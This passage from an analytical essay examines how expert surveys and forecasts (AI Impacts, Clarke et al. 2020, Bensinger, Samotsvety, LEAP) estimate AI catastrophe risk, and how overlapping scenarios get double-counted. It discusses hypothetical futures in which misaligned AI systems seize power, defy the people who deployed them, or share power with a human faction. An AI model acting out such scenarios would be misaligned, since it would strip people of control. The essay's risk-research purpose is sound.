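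An AI-enabled human takeover in which the systems remain obedient also raises the question of whether the human species has been disempowered, but it does not involve a loss of control over AI. It therefore counts only under the broad question if "disempowerment of the human species" is read widely, and under neither question if the phrase is read strictly.

These differences can be large. The respondent from the earlier examples assigns 12% to AI takeover alone, 6% to human takeover alone and 7% to mixed outcomes. If the mixed outcomes are all partnerships, and we ignore extinctions in which nobody takes power, this respondent will answer the broad question with 12% on the strict reading and 25% on the wide one.

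A reader might add the respondent's 13% for human takeover of every kind, taken from another survey, to the broad answer. On the strict reading, the sum is 12 + 13, which gives the correct total of 25%. On the wide reading, the broad answer already includes every human takeover, so the sum is 25 + 13, or 38%, which counts those takeovers twice. The reader can't tell from the published answers which sum applies.

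The two readings might help explain the reversal. A question about "future AI advances" may make respondents think about the fate of the species and leave out futures in which a ruler survives. A question about losing control may make them think about whether anyone can still command the machines, which the figurehead clearly cannot. Respondents would then give a higher answer to the narrower question while holding the same beliefs. This is a guess, but AI Impacts is well placed to check it, because it tests new questions in interviews where people think aloud about what the words mean.

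### A probability for one danger and a rating for the other

AI Impacts has not asked researchers for the probability that people will use AI to seize or keep power. Its 2023 survey covered authoritarian rule in a separate section, where 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, from no concern to extreme concern. One scenario was that authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations. Grace and colleagues report that 73% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

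That 73% is a share of respondents, whereas the 5% or 10% for catastrophe is a probability, so the two can't be added or converted into each other. Grace and colleagues note that a respondent might find a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the ratings do not separate these reasons. The scenario is also much milder than a human takeover. A government that already monitors its citizens with facial recognition would fit it, even if that government gained no power over the rest of the world and the monitoring ended with the next change of regime.

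The same list has two scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals. In one the systems cause a catastrophe, and in the other they become very powerful and reduce the role of humans in making decisions. In the 2024 wave, according to Portfolio, 46% of respondents said the first deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 43% said so of the second. The scenario about authoritarian rulers was among several for which the figure was between 69% and 72%. Respondents may have been more concerned about that scenario because AI surveillance has already begun, so the ratings don't show that they consider human takeover more likely than AI takeover.

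A respondent who imagines the figurehead case could reasonably express extreme concern about both authoritarian rulers and AI with the wrong goals. The same future would then count towards two ratings, which isn't a problem because nobody adds the ratings together to get a total risk.

The list may still have influenced the probabilities. About half the respondents in 2023, chosen at random, rated these scenarios before the survey mentioned human extinction, so they had thought about dictators as well as misaligned AI before estimating the probability of catastrophe. The other half had not been shown the list. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymized answers, so other researchers could compare the two halves. If people who saw the list gave higher estimates, that would suggest it reminded them of futures they would otherwise have left out. The comparison would not show which futures,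 since the list also includes engineered viruses, unemployment and false information.

### Five grades that add to 100%

Another question in the survey avoids double counting. It asks respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% among five grades of how good or bad its overall long-run effect on humanity will be. In the figures below, the first column is from the 2016 survey, as reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the middle column is from 2023, when 2,704 people answered.

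| Long-run effect on humanity | Median, 2016 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 9% |

Each respondent can put any future in exactly one of the five grades, because a future has one overall value, however it came about. The means therefore add to 100%. The medians add to 80% in 2016 and 75% in 2023, although each respondent's answers were supposed to add to 100%, because the respondent with the median answer for one grade usually doesn't have the median answer for the others. Subtracting the medians for the four better grades from 100% in 2023 would give 30% for extremely bad outcomes, but the actual median was 5%.

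Respondents can put each of the three test futures in a single category without deciding who is in charge, though they may disagree about which category fits. For example, someone who thinks the partnership would be cruel to everyone outside the faction can call it extremely bad, while someone who expects a dull but tolerable life under it can call it bad on balance.

However, the answer contains no information about control. "Extremely bad" covers the figurehead, a dictator with obedient machines, an engineered plague and a war between armies of robots. Mixed outcomes are bad by definition, so those brought about by high-level machine intelligence must fall in the two lowest grades, which had a combined mean of 27% in 2023. Their average probability can therefore be at most 27%, but this limit is too high to be useful because the two grades also include every other bad effect, such as mass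 unemployment.

The opening assumption also leaves a gap. A junta could seize power using AI that is still worse than people at many tasks, and keep power after better systems arrive. A respondent who takes the question literally would leave out this coup, because it would be an effect of the earlier systems and the question covers only the effects of high-level machine intelligence.

Everyone who was asked about extinction or disempowerment had also been asked about the five grades, so the grades can be used to check the other questions. Grace and colleagues note that the medians were similar, at 5% for "extremely bad" and 5% or 10% for the direct questions. They suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind may have involved extinction or something close to it.

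The means, by contrast, were 16.2% for the direct broad question and only 9% for "extremely bad", although permanent and severe disempowerment would seem to be extremely bad almost by definition. Some respondents may think that humanity could lose control of its future and still live quite well.

The answer format is a second possible explanation. The pull towards equal shares draws answers towards 20% when there are five grades and towards 50% on a yes-or-no question. If both questions concerned the same event, a weight of about one quarter on equal shares would produce the whole difference of roughly 7 points. That is more than the 10% assumed in the earlier examples, but the pull is in the same direction as the observed difference.

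Answers using these grades also vary between samples. The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 524 machine-learning researchers used the same grades and gave "extremely bad" a median of 2%.

### The critics and the surveyors' reply

Some critics doubt that the respondents represent AI researchers as a whole. Scientific American said the 2023 survey may have been "biased toward an alarmist perspective". People who worry about AI might be more willing to take a 15-minute survey about it.

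Grace answers this point fairly well in the AI Impacts FAQ. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among those who had given the subject little or no thought, so committed activists cannot be responsible for the headline figure. The 85% who did not take part may still differ in other ways, and Grace accepts that this kind of bias is hard to eliminate.

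Another objection is that AI researchers might write 5% when they mean a tiny chance, as the gap between the public's percentages and its "1 in X" answers suggests. Grace finds this hard to believe, because a person who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. She also notes that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest. If the high numbers were a mistake, one would expect more thought to lower them.

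Other critics object to treating the answers as expert predictions. AI researchers know how the systems work, but nobody has a tested method for forecasting what such systems will do to the world. Grace and colleagues largely agree, warning that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting, and they give an example of how unreliable the answers can be. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but a different group, asked about every occupation, gave a 50% chance by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. The differences between the extinction questions are small by comparison.

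Grace defends the surveys on more modest grounds. Thousands of answers disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, and she would rather they used the guesses of many well-informed people than those of whoever is in charge. The first argument works on any reading of "disempowerment", because it only requires many researchers to take the danger seriously. But a government deciding how to divide its spending between guarding against misaligned AI and would-be dictators needs to know which of these dangers the researchers had in mind.

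Grace concedes most to the critics on the question of which extremely bad outcomes the respondents were imagining, and she lists the uncertainty about this among the survey's main weaknesses. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind, and in conversation AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. She adds that the word "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does, so reporting the result as a "risk of extinction" can mislead people about what the researchers fear.

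## The 2020 survey that divided AI catastrophe into five scenarios

The AI Impacts surveys did not establish which catastrophes their respondents had in mind. A smaller survey, sent in August 2020 to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, asked about this directly. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) report the 75 responses in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Most of the people surveyed worked on AI risk professionally, so they were a much narrower and more worried group than the AI researchers whom AI Impacts contacted.

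The survey asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then to give the probability of each of five scenarios and of "other scenarios". Their answers therefore don't measure how likely they thought such a catastrophe was. The blogger Scott Alexander reports some of those estimates in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, citing the team's unpublished full paper. The median probability of an AI catastrophe was about 10%, and individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% probability, and misuse a 12% probability if one occurs, therefore gives a catastrophe through misuse a 1.2% probability.

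Such shares depend heavily on where respondents count mixed outcomes. In the earlier example, counting them differently raised AI takeover from 48% to 76% of the total.

### Five definitions and two exclusion clauses

Three of the scenarios concern misaligned AI. One is named after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a label the team later thought was probably a mistake because the book describes many scenarios. The other two come from *What failure looks like*, a two-part essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

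| Scenario | What happens | Exclusion clause |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what people value | None |
| *What failure looks like*, Part 2 | Training accidentally makes several AIs seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future | None |
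| *What failure looks like*, Part 1 | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future | Cases where Superintelligence or Part 2 also occurs |
| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, and deliberate human actions are the immediate cause of a catastrophe that would not have happened without those developments | None |
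| Misuse | One or more actors intentionally misuse AI, and this causes the catastrophe | Misuse in a war that would not have happened without developments in AI |

If AIs pursued crude targets for decades, gradually pushed people aside, and then seized power outright, the outcome would fit both parts of Christiano's essay. The clause in Part 1 assigns it to Part 2 alone. Superintelligence and Part 2 need no such clause to separate them, because Superintelligence requires a single AI and Part 2 requires several.

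Misuse and War overlap because Misuse excludes only misuse in wars that AI brought about, while War also covers wars that would have happened anyway, provided AI made them catastrophic. For example, two states might fight over a border for reasons unrelated to AI, and one might release a pathogen, designed with AI, that kills everyone. This counts as War because AI made the war worse and people caused the catastrophe deliberately. It also counts as Misuse, and the exclusion doesn't apply because the war would have started without AI.

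Neither clause separates Misuse from the three misaligned-AI scenarios, and mixed outcomes fall on that boundary. Misuse has to cause the catastrophe, but the definition leaves open whether it must be the last cause and whether the people responsible must want the result. War, by contrast, requires human action to be the immediate cause, so a war that only leaves people too weak to resist a later AI takeover belongs with misaligned AI.

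### Where the test futures fit

The team did not ask about the figurehead, succession or partnership cases, so their places on the list have to be inferred from the definitions.

The figurehead case fits Misuse, because the president deliberately used AI to defeat his opponents, which led to the catastrophe. It also fits one of the misaligned-AI scenarios, but which one depends on the details. If several influence-seeking systems now run the country and the president's signature has no effect, people have lost all influence and the case is Part 2. If he still has a little influence and the systems are pursuing something crude, such as his approval rating, it is closer to Part 1. If a single system quickly came to dominate the world, it is Superintelligence.

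The succession fits Misuse because of the junta's coup and, if several systems replace the junta, it also fits Part 2 because of what happens afterwards. A respondent could reasonably exclude it from Misuse because the coup did not cause the later loss of control, since another government might have brought in the same systems. Respondents could also classify it as Misuse by what happens first, or as Part 2 by who holds power at the end. Some may well have thought about the order of events. Clarke and colleagues report that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for Superintelligence since their first year in the field, and suggest that these respondents may now expect other scenarios to happen first.

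The partnership is easiest to place under Misuse, if knowingly sharing power with a misaligned system counts as misusing it. It does not fit Part 2, because the faction keeps some influence. It might fit Part 1, which requires people to lose only "some influence", but that scenario also involves AI with easily measured goals, which the AI in the partnership need not have. Superintelligence is doubtful too, since a system that must share power has not achieved complete domination. Respondents who found none of these convincing could choose "other".

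At least two of the three futures can therefore be counted twice if a respondent judges each scenario separately. If the respondent makes the six answers add to 100%, double counting can't inflate the total, but the shares still depend on which answer the respondent counts mixed outcomes under. Respondents chose each probability from a list instead of typing a number, so their answers may not have added to exactly 100%.

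### Dictatorship, and what respondents wrote under "other"

Readers of the survey disagreed about how to classify an AI-enabled human takeover with fully obedient systems, though this case should be simpler. Alexander takes Misuse to include a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent and entrench itself forever, a permanent oligarchy of billionaires, and terrorists who destroy the world with new weapons. Martin, who had access to everything respondents wrote under "other", describes the misuse in the survey's category as destructive. Some of the "other" responses described a world that AI had made "too-stable" and extremely bad, so he created a separate category for totalitarianism.

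This is some of the best available evidence that respondents actually used the categories differently. At least some of them apparently did not count a lasting dictatorship as Misuse, though anyone who read the definition as Alexander did would have. The evidence is indirect, and some of the answers may have described a society that became locked in without anyone intending it, in which case "other" was the right category.

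Clarke's later list, *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (2022), gives "stable totalitarianism" its own branch, separate from "misaligned power-seeking AI". The totalitarianism branch covers a relatively small group that uses AI to subjugate the rest of the world for a long time. A human takeover with obedient AI now clearly belongs there, although the succession could still fit either branch.

Respondents also used "other" for dangers that didn't involve a dictator or an AI turning against people. Martin lists fragile automated infrastructure, the slow erosion of values and institutions, and AI systems that run bureaucracies without human oversight. Most of these scenarios had never been written up publicly. But at least a few respondents used "other" for scenarios they explicitly described as variations on Superintelligence or on one of Christiano's two scenarios. Some of the probability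 under "other" therefore belongs with misaligned AI, so the total for the three named scenarios understates the share of the danger that respondents attributed to misaligned AI.

The survey added to the confusion by defining a catastrophe "due to AI" as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that people could have prevented by building a well-behaved AI. Such a war would have to go under "other", because the War scenario covers only wars that developments in AI helped to cause. The team said it had meant to include such cases and should have made that clear. One respondent remembered being unsure what to do with them.

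### Why the medians do not add up

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "other". The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". Respondents gave "other" more than any named scenario, but this may still have been too little, as it was when mechanics who saw a shortened fault tree estimated its catch-all.

The six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%. As with the five grades in the AI Impacts survey, a total below 100% does not by itself mean that respondents left anything out.

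None of the misaligned-AI scenarios had a median above 12.5%, so the three medians add up to at most 37.5%. But when Clarke and colleagues added up each respondent's answers for these scenarios before taking the median, the result was 50%. An invented example with three respondents shows how this can happen.

| | Superintelligence | Part 2 | Part 1 | Respondent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 40% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
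| Respondent B | 5% | 40% | 5% | 50% |
| Respondent C | 5% | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Mean | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50% |

All three respondents think misaligned AI would account for half of all catastrophes, but each considers a different scenario most likely. For each scenario, two of them give a low answer and one gives a high answer, so the median is low. The medians add up to only 15%, while the means add up to 50%.

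The real answers had a similar pattern. A quarter of respondents gave the Superintelligence scenario 5% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. For every scenario, at least one person answered 70% or higher. These high answers raise the mean but hardly affect the median, which is why each published mean is higher than the corresponding median.

Martin writes that War, Misuse and "other" cover around 40% of the probability, "going by medians", which is the sum of the three options' medians. But if each respondent's six answers added to 100%, the median respondent gave 50% to misaligned AI and left 50% for those three options. The 40% figure therefore makes human misuse and the unlisted dangers look less important than respondents thought they were.

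Means avoid this problem if the same people answer every question and each person's answers add to 100%. The team asked respondents not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so a somewhat different group may have answered each question. The published ranges put the sum of the six means between 100% and 115%. Any excess over 100% could come from double counting or from the one-hour rule.

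The rule may have raised the means in another way. Clarke warns in a retrospective, *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, that people who have thought longer about a scenario are likely to take it more seriously. If the people who skipped a scenario would have given it a low probability, its published mean is too high.

### Three places out of six

Alexander was surprised that the scenarios came out so even. He had expected war and misuse to rank above Superintelligence, if only because people could cause a catastrophe with AI before machines could take over by themselves.

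The number of options may have affected the answers. An equal share among six options is 16.7%, and the means for all the named scenarios were within two percentage points of that. Three of the six options describe misaligned AI, so someone with no opinion who split the probability equally would give misaligned AI 50%, the same as the median respondent's total.

Most respondents clearly did not just divide 100% by six, since 64% gave at least three scenarios 10% or less each. Averages can also come out even when specialists disagree strongly. But respondents' median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die), and people that unsure should be especially prone to giving scenarios similar shares. A list with one misaligned-AI scenario and three kinds of misuse might well have produced a lower figure than 50% for misaligned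 AI. The survey cannot show how much lower, because the team tested only one list.

### What the team conceded about overlap

The team knew about the overlap before it sent out the survey. In about ten trial sessions, testers thought aloud as they answered the questions, and they disagreed about whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive. According to *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, the team sometimes made a change one tester suggested, and the next tester suggested reversing it.

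Several respondents then pointed out that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive, and Clarke agrees in his retrospective. The team listed the survey's limitations in a separate document, and in replies to readers it singled out mutual exclusivity as one of them. Clarke suspects that even respondents who were happy with the categories understood them somewhat differently. He calls this failure "silent" because the people running a survey can combine the answers without noticing that respondents have answered different questions. He also doubts that sharper definitions would have solved the problem, since no way of dividing the scenarios would have satisfied the vast majority of participants.

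Alexander reports that people in policy were slightly more concerned about war and misuse, and people in technical work about AI systems that optimise for the wrong thing. He found the graphs hard to read, but estimated the difference as roughly 10% versus 15%. The two groups may expect different futures. They may also expect some of the same mixed outcomes but classify them by the part they know best, with a policy researcher noticing the coup and an engineer noticing the misaligned system.

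In 2023 a reader, Maxime Riché, used the survey to compare kinds of work on AI risk. He matched each scenario to a field that might prevent it and estimated that work on cooperation would be only about half as important as work on the harder parts of AI alignment. Clarke doubted that the results could support such a comparison, partly because "there's overlap between the scenarios". Riché was unsure, but replied that the overlap between the three misaligned-AI scenarios and the other two, War and Misuse, did not seem huge.

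Clarke may be right about how likely mixed outcomes are, but he gave no estimate, and the definitions do not keep the overlap small because their exclusion clauses apply only within each of his two groups. When another reader asked about correlations between answers, Clarke found only weak ones between some pairs of scenarios, which reveal little about the overlap. Respondents who counted many mixed outcomes under both Misuse and Part 2 would give high answers to both, producing a positive correlation. But giving more probability to one scenario usually means giving less to the others, which tends to make correlations negative, so a weak correlation is compatible with a large overlap or with none.

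## Forecasts in which the same people judged two overlapping causes

AI Impacts put its broad and narrow questions to different people. In two smaller exercises, the same people answered two overlapping questions, so their answers can be checked more closely for consistency. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger asked researchers about two possible causes of a much worse future. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe of any kind and the risk of a misaligned AI takeover.

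### One loss and two causes

Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He sent his survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and a few other organisations, and 44 replied. In both questions, the outcome was that "the overall value of the future will be drastically less than it could have ...". In the *research question*, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". In the *intentions question*, it was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

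The median answers were 0.2 (20%) for the research question and 0.3 (30%) for the intentions question. The means were about 0.3 and 0.4.

The research question overlaps with the intentions question, since safety research is supposed to make AI do what people want, but each covers futures that the other leaves out. For the research question, Bensinger told respondents to compare our future with that of a world that made an enormous effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years before anyone built human-level AI. If the problem has no solution, even that effort would fail, and the resulting catastrophe counts only under the intentions question. So does a catastrophe that happens because the research succeeds but the people building AI ignore it, which one respondent thought possible. Another respondent thought that so much research might also help to prevent nuclear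 war or make society more resistant to authoritarian rule. If better research would have prevented a dictatorship, and the dictator's AI did as it was told, that dictatorship counts only under the research question.

Bensinger published comments from 19 respondents together with their answers. Twelve gave a higher probability to the intentions question, five gave a higher probability to the research question, and two gave both the same probability. If either event contained the other, at least five of these people would have contradicted themselves.

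Their answers also show some of the overlap, which the published totals do not. For eight of the 19, the two answers add up to more than 100%, which is impossible for events that never happen together. One person answered 80% and 70%. The chance of at least one event is 150% minus the overlap, and it can't exceed 100%, so this person must give at least a 50% chance to both causes being at work. Bensinger noticed that people with high estimates were more likely to leave comments, so these eight are probably not typical. For the respondent who answered 10% and 12%, the overlap could be anything from zero to 10%.

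### How far a reading can move one person's answer

Four respondents also said how they would have answered if they had read a question differently. All the percentages in this table come from their comments.

| Question | Answer given | Answer on another reading | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 15% | about 30% | Whether research continues while people build the AI, or ends with a blueprint handed to the builders |
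| Intentions | 50% | about 15% | Whether to count futures that fall short only because AI never became capable enough |
| Intentions | 56% | about 38% | Whether the AI has to defy its deployers, or only do things that are bad for the future |
| Intentions | 96% | about 85% | Whether a disaster is unintended if the deployers did not care what happened |

These comments come from only four people, but they are direct evidence that wording can change a person's answer while their beliefs stay the same. In the first two rows, the answer changes by a factor of two or more.

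The third row is the most relevant to human takeover. This respondent pointed out that the people deploying AI may want things that are bad for the future, in which case disobedient AI could be an improvement. They answered 56% because they assumed Bensinger meant AI doing harm in general, and would have answered 38% to the literal wording. Harm done by obedient AI presumably accounts for much of the 18-point difference. If so, a reader who takes the 56% as an estimate of misalignment unknowingly counts some human misuse of AI.

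Other respondents were unsure what counted as a loss. One, who answered 20% to both questions, could not tell whether it included a future that was far better than the present but could have been better still, and tried to compromise between the two readings.

The overall figures depend heavily on who replied, which makes comparisons with other surveys risky. MIRI staff gave a mean of 80% on the intentions question, and OpenAI staff about 21%. The 10% median for any AI catastrophe in Clarke and colleagues' 2020 survey is a third of Bensinger's median for the intentions question, even though the 2020 figure also covered deliberate misuse. But MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier survey. Bensinger also noted that the earlier survey's answer list had fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made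 low answers seem more normal.

### Whose intentions count

If a dictator's AI obeys him, the outcome clearly doesn't count under the intentions question, however terrible it is, because the systems do what the person deploying them wanted.

The figurehead and the succession seem to count, because in both the AI ends up defying the people who deployed it. But the loss also has to result from that defiance. If the junta in the succession would have ruled forever and made the future nearly worthless, a respondent could reasonably say that the coup had already caused the loss before the newer systems defied the junta. A respondent who expected the junta to fall or become milder would blame the systems. The same reasoning applies to the president in the figurehead case.

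The partnership is also unclear because the faction may not have deployed the AI. If the AI keeps to its deal with the faction, it is arguably doing what the faction intended. But if a company built the system for customer service and it approached the faction on its own initiative, then it defied the company's intentions completely, and the outcome counts.

Respondents might group these futures differently again when answering the research question. They could count all three, as well as the future in which the dictator's AI obeys him, if they think a huge research effort would have produced AI that refuses to take part in coups.

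### Two thirds or four fifths

Samotsvety's members have strong forecasting records, though mostly on geopolitics and technology over periods of less than a year. Eli Lifland, one of the group's founders, collected answers from 11 of them for Samotsvety (2022). They gave a 25% probability of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and a 38% probability of existential catastrophe from AI if people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. In the second question, AGI meant roughly AI that transforms the world as much as a cheap substitute for all human labour would.

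The newsletter Future Matters first reported these figures as suggesting that takeover made up roughly two thirds of the total risk, since 25 is about 66% of 38. Lifland replied that the two numbers were not comparable, because the 38% is conditional on advanced AI arriving and the 25% is not. The group gave an 81% probability of transformative AI by 2100, so the chance of takeover if it arrives is 25% divided by 81%, or about 31%, which is about 82% of 38%. The newsletter corrected its summary to "roughly four fifths".

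Lifland also published separate figures for the five forecasters who, before joining the group, had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. The same calculation works for these figures.

| | Takeover, if advanced AI arrives | Any AI catastrophe, if advanced AI arrives | Takeover's share | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11, uncorrected | 25% | 38% | 66% | 13 points |
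| All 11, corrected | 31% | 38% | 82% | 7 points |
| The five, corrected | 16% | 23% | 71% | 7 points |

The correction cuts the 13-point remainder almost in half, so 13 points is nearly twice the corrected estimate of the risk from everything except takeover.

The corrected share is still approximate because the two forecasts have different conditions. The 31% is conditional on transformative AI by 2100, and the 38% on AGI by 2070. AI that arrives sooner may be more dangerous, since there is less time to prepare. If the chance of takeover were 36% given AGI by 2070, takeover would make up 95% of the 38%, leaving 2 points. Less than a week after publishing the forecasts, Lifland (2022) wrote in *Forecasting thread* that he knew of no survey that had asked how risk varies with the date AI arrives, though he thought the question extremely important.

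The deadlines also differ. A takeover in 2110 by systems first built in 2065 counts towards the 38%, which has no end date, but not towards the 25%. Part of the remainder may therefore be misaligned takeover.

Lifland's method of combining the answers can also distort how much probability is left for other catastrophes. For each question he dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds, which for two forecasters means multiplying their odds and taking the square root. If one forecaster gives 10% to takeover and 20% to any catastrophe, and another gives 80% and 90%, each leaves 10 points for other catastrophes, but their combined answers of 40% and 60% leave 20. Samotsvety's forecasters disagreed about as widely, with answers from 3% to 91.5% on takeover and from 4% to 98% on any catastrophe. Only their individual answers could show how much they left for other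 catastrophes.

### Why the remainder is not human takeover

The forecasters gave no estimate of AI-enabled human takeover. The last 7 points could be read as one only if AI takeover and human takeover were the sole dangers counted. In a footnote to the 38%, Lifland explains just that it includes any existential catastrophe caused by AI. He considered the catastrophes other than misaligned takeover "non-negligible" and guessed that several others in the group did too, but he gave most weight to misaligned takeover.

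Those other catastrophes include wars and accidents in which nobody takes over. In Samotsvety (2023), an update to the group's forecasts of when AGI will arrive, one forecaster mentioned that existential risks other than misalignment would rise as people use AI, for example in the command of nuclear weapons. A nuclear war that began this way could be an existential catastrophe from AI, but it would leave neither a dictator nor an AI in charge.

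The remainder also includes every mixed outcome except those the forecaster called a misaligned takeover. This can make it larger or smaller than the probability of human takeover. Suppose the respondent from the earlier examples, whose takeover total is 25%, also gives 5% to wars and accidents caused by AI and regards all of these outcomes as existential catastrophes.

| Reading of "misaligned AI takeover" | Takeover answer | Remainder | What the remainder contains |
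|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 19% | 11% | Human takeover alone (6%), wars and accidents (5%) |
| Exclusive | 12% | 18% | Human takeover alone (6%), mixed outcomes (7%), wars and accidents (5%) |

Neither remainder equals the respondent's probability of human takeover, which is 13% with mixed outcomes and 6% without them. On the inclusive reading, the remainder understates the total probability of human takeover, even though it also includes wars and accidents unrelated to takeover.

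The 38% may not include some human takeovers, in which case subtracting from it would miss them too. A forecaster who expects a lasting dictator to be fairly benevolent, or thinks people could still live well under one, might not call the result an existential catastrophe.

Most of the forecasters would probably have counted the succession if it finished before 2100, because it ends in a plain misaligned takeover. Lifland's comments four years later suggest that he would count the figurehead too. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, he described a world that misaligned systems effectively control while people still formally approve some decisions. He treated this as part of an AI takeover. The other ten forecasters may have read the question differently. Of the three test futures, the partnership is the most likely to end up in the remainder, because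 a human faction keeps real power.

### Newer forecasts by the same group

The 25% and 38% date from September 2022. By January 2023 a very similar set of forecasters put the probability of AGI by 2100 at about 81%, up from 73% a few months before, though they had also changed the definition of AGI. They did not update their estimates of the risk of catastrophe or takeover. The posts listed on Samotsvety's website, the newest from October 2024, include no later forecast of takeover.

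For that post, Samotsvety (2024), seven forecasters estimated how likely various dangers were to kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. They gave AI 10%, with individual answers from 1% to 40%. This estimate cannot replace the older figures because it would not count a human-AI partnership that took power without much killing, and it might count a war fought with AI weapons even if the war ended in a stable peace.

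Unlike the 2022 questions, the post has an explicit rule for overlaps, which is that an event counts under every heading it fits. A biological weapon invented by AI and used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. The answers add up to about 98%, and one forecaster correctly treated a total of around 1 as an expected number of catastrophes rather than a probability.

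The rule did not specify what counted under "AI". One forecaster assumed that it included wars fought with AI, along with misuse and takeover. They gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 70% chance of a million deaths from AI if it arrived and 20% if it did not, so their overall chance of that many deaths was 40%. In another comment, a forecaster called war fairly likely, largely because of superintelligence, but was "not sure whether AI-caused wars count there".

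## The 2026 expert panel that asked about AI catastrophe and authoritarian backsliding

In Samotsvety's 2024 forecast, one participant did not know whether a war caused by AI belonged under "AI". A much larger panel faced a similar problem in 2026. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts about once a month from AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its ninth survey, Wave 9, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, and how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

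A takeover can fall outside both questions, and some futures would count toward both, so the two questions do not split takeover risk into an AI half and a human half.

### Who answered

The panel's experts are a more mixed group than the AI researchers and safety specialists in the earlier surveys. According to LEAP (2025), the 277 experts in Wave 2 included 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Wave 2 also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The numbers for Wave 9 may differ somewhat.

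In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. They also found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

### The catastrophe forecasts

In Wave 9, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That is more than 800 million of the roughly eight billion people alive today.

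Panelists gave separate answers for different rates of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The middle column below gives the median expert's answer when the question assumed neither scenario, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

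| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | No scenario assumed | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. The 2030 comparison is less reliable because 0.08% is very small, and the Forecasting Research Institute had already found that the public's answers changed enormously depending on whether they were given as percentages or as "1 in X".

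The institute also asked about a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert gave 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 10% with no scenario assumed. Every AI-related catastrophe is also a catastrophe from some cause, so a respondent can subtract their AI-related probability from their any-cause probability without double counting.

To find how much of the danger experts attribute to AI, the institute divided each respondent's AI figure by the same person's figure for all causes. The median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. Dividing the published medians for the rapid scenario (10% by 15%) happens to give 67% as well, but the two methods can give very different results, as an example with three invented respondents shows.

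| | AI-related | Any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Respondent B | 2% | 4% | 50% |
| Respondent C | 6% | 8% | 75% |
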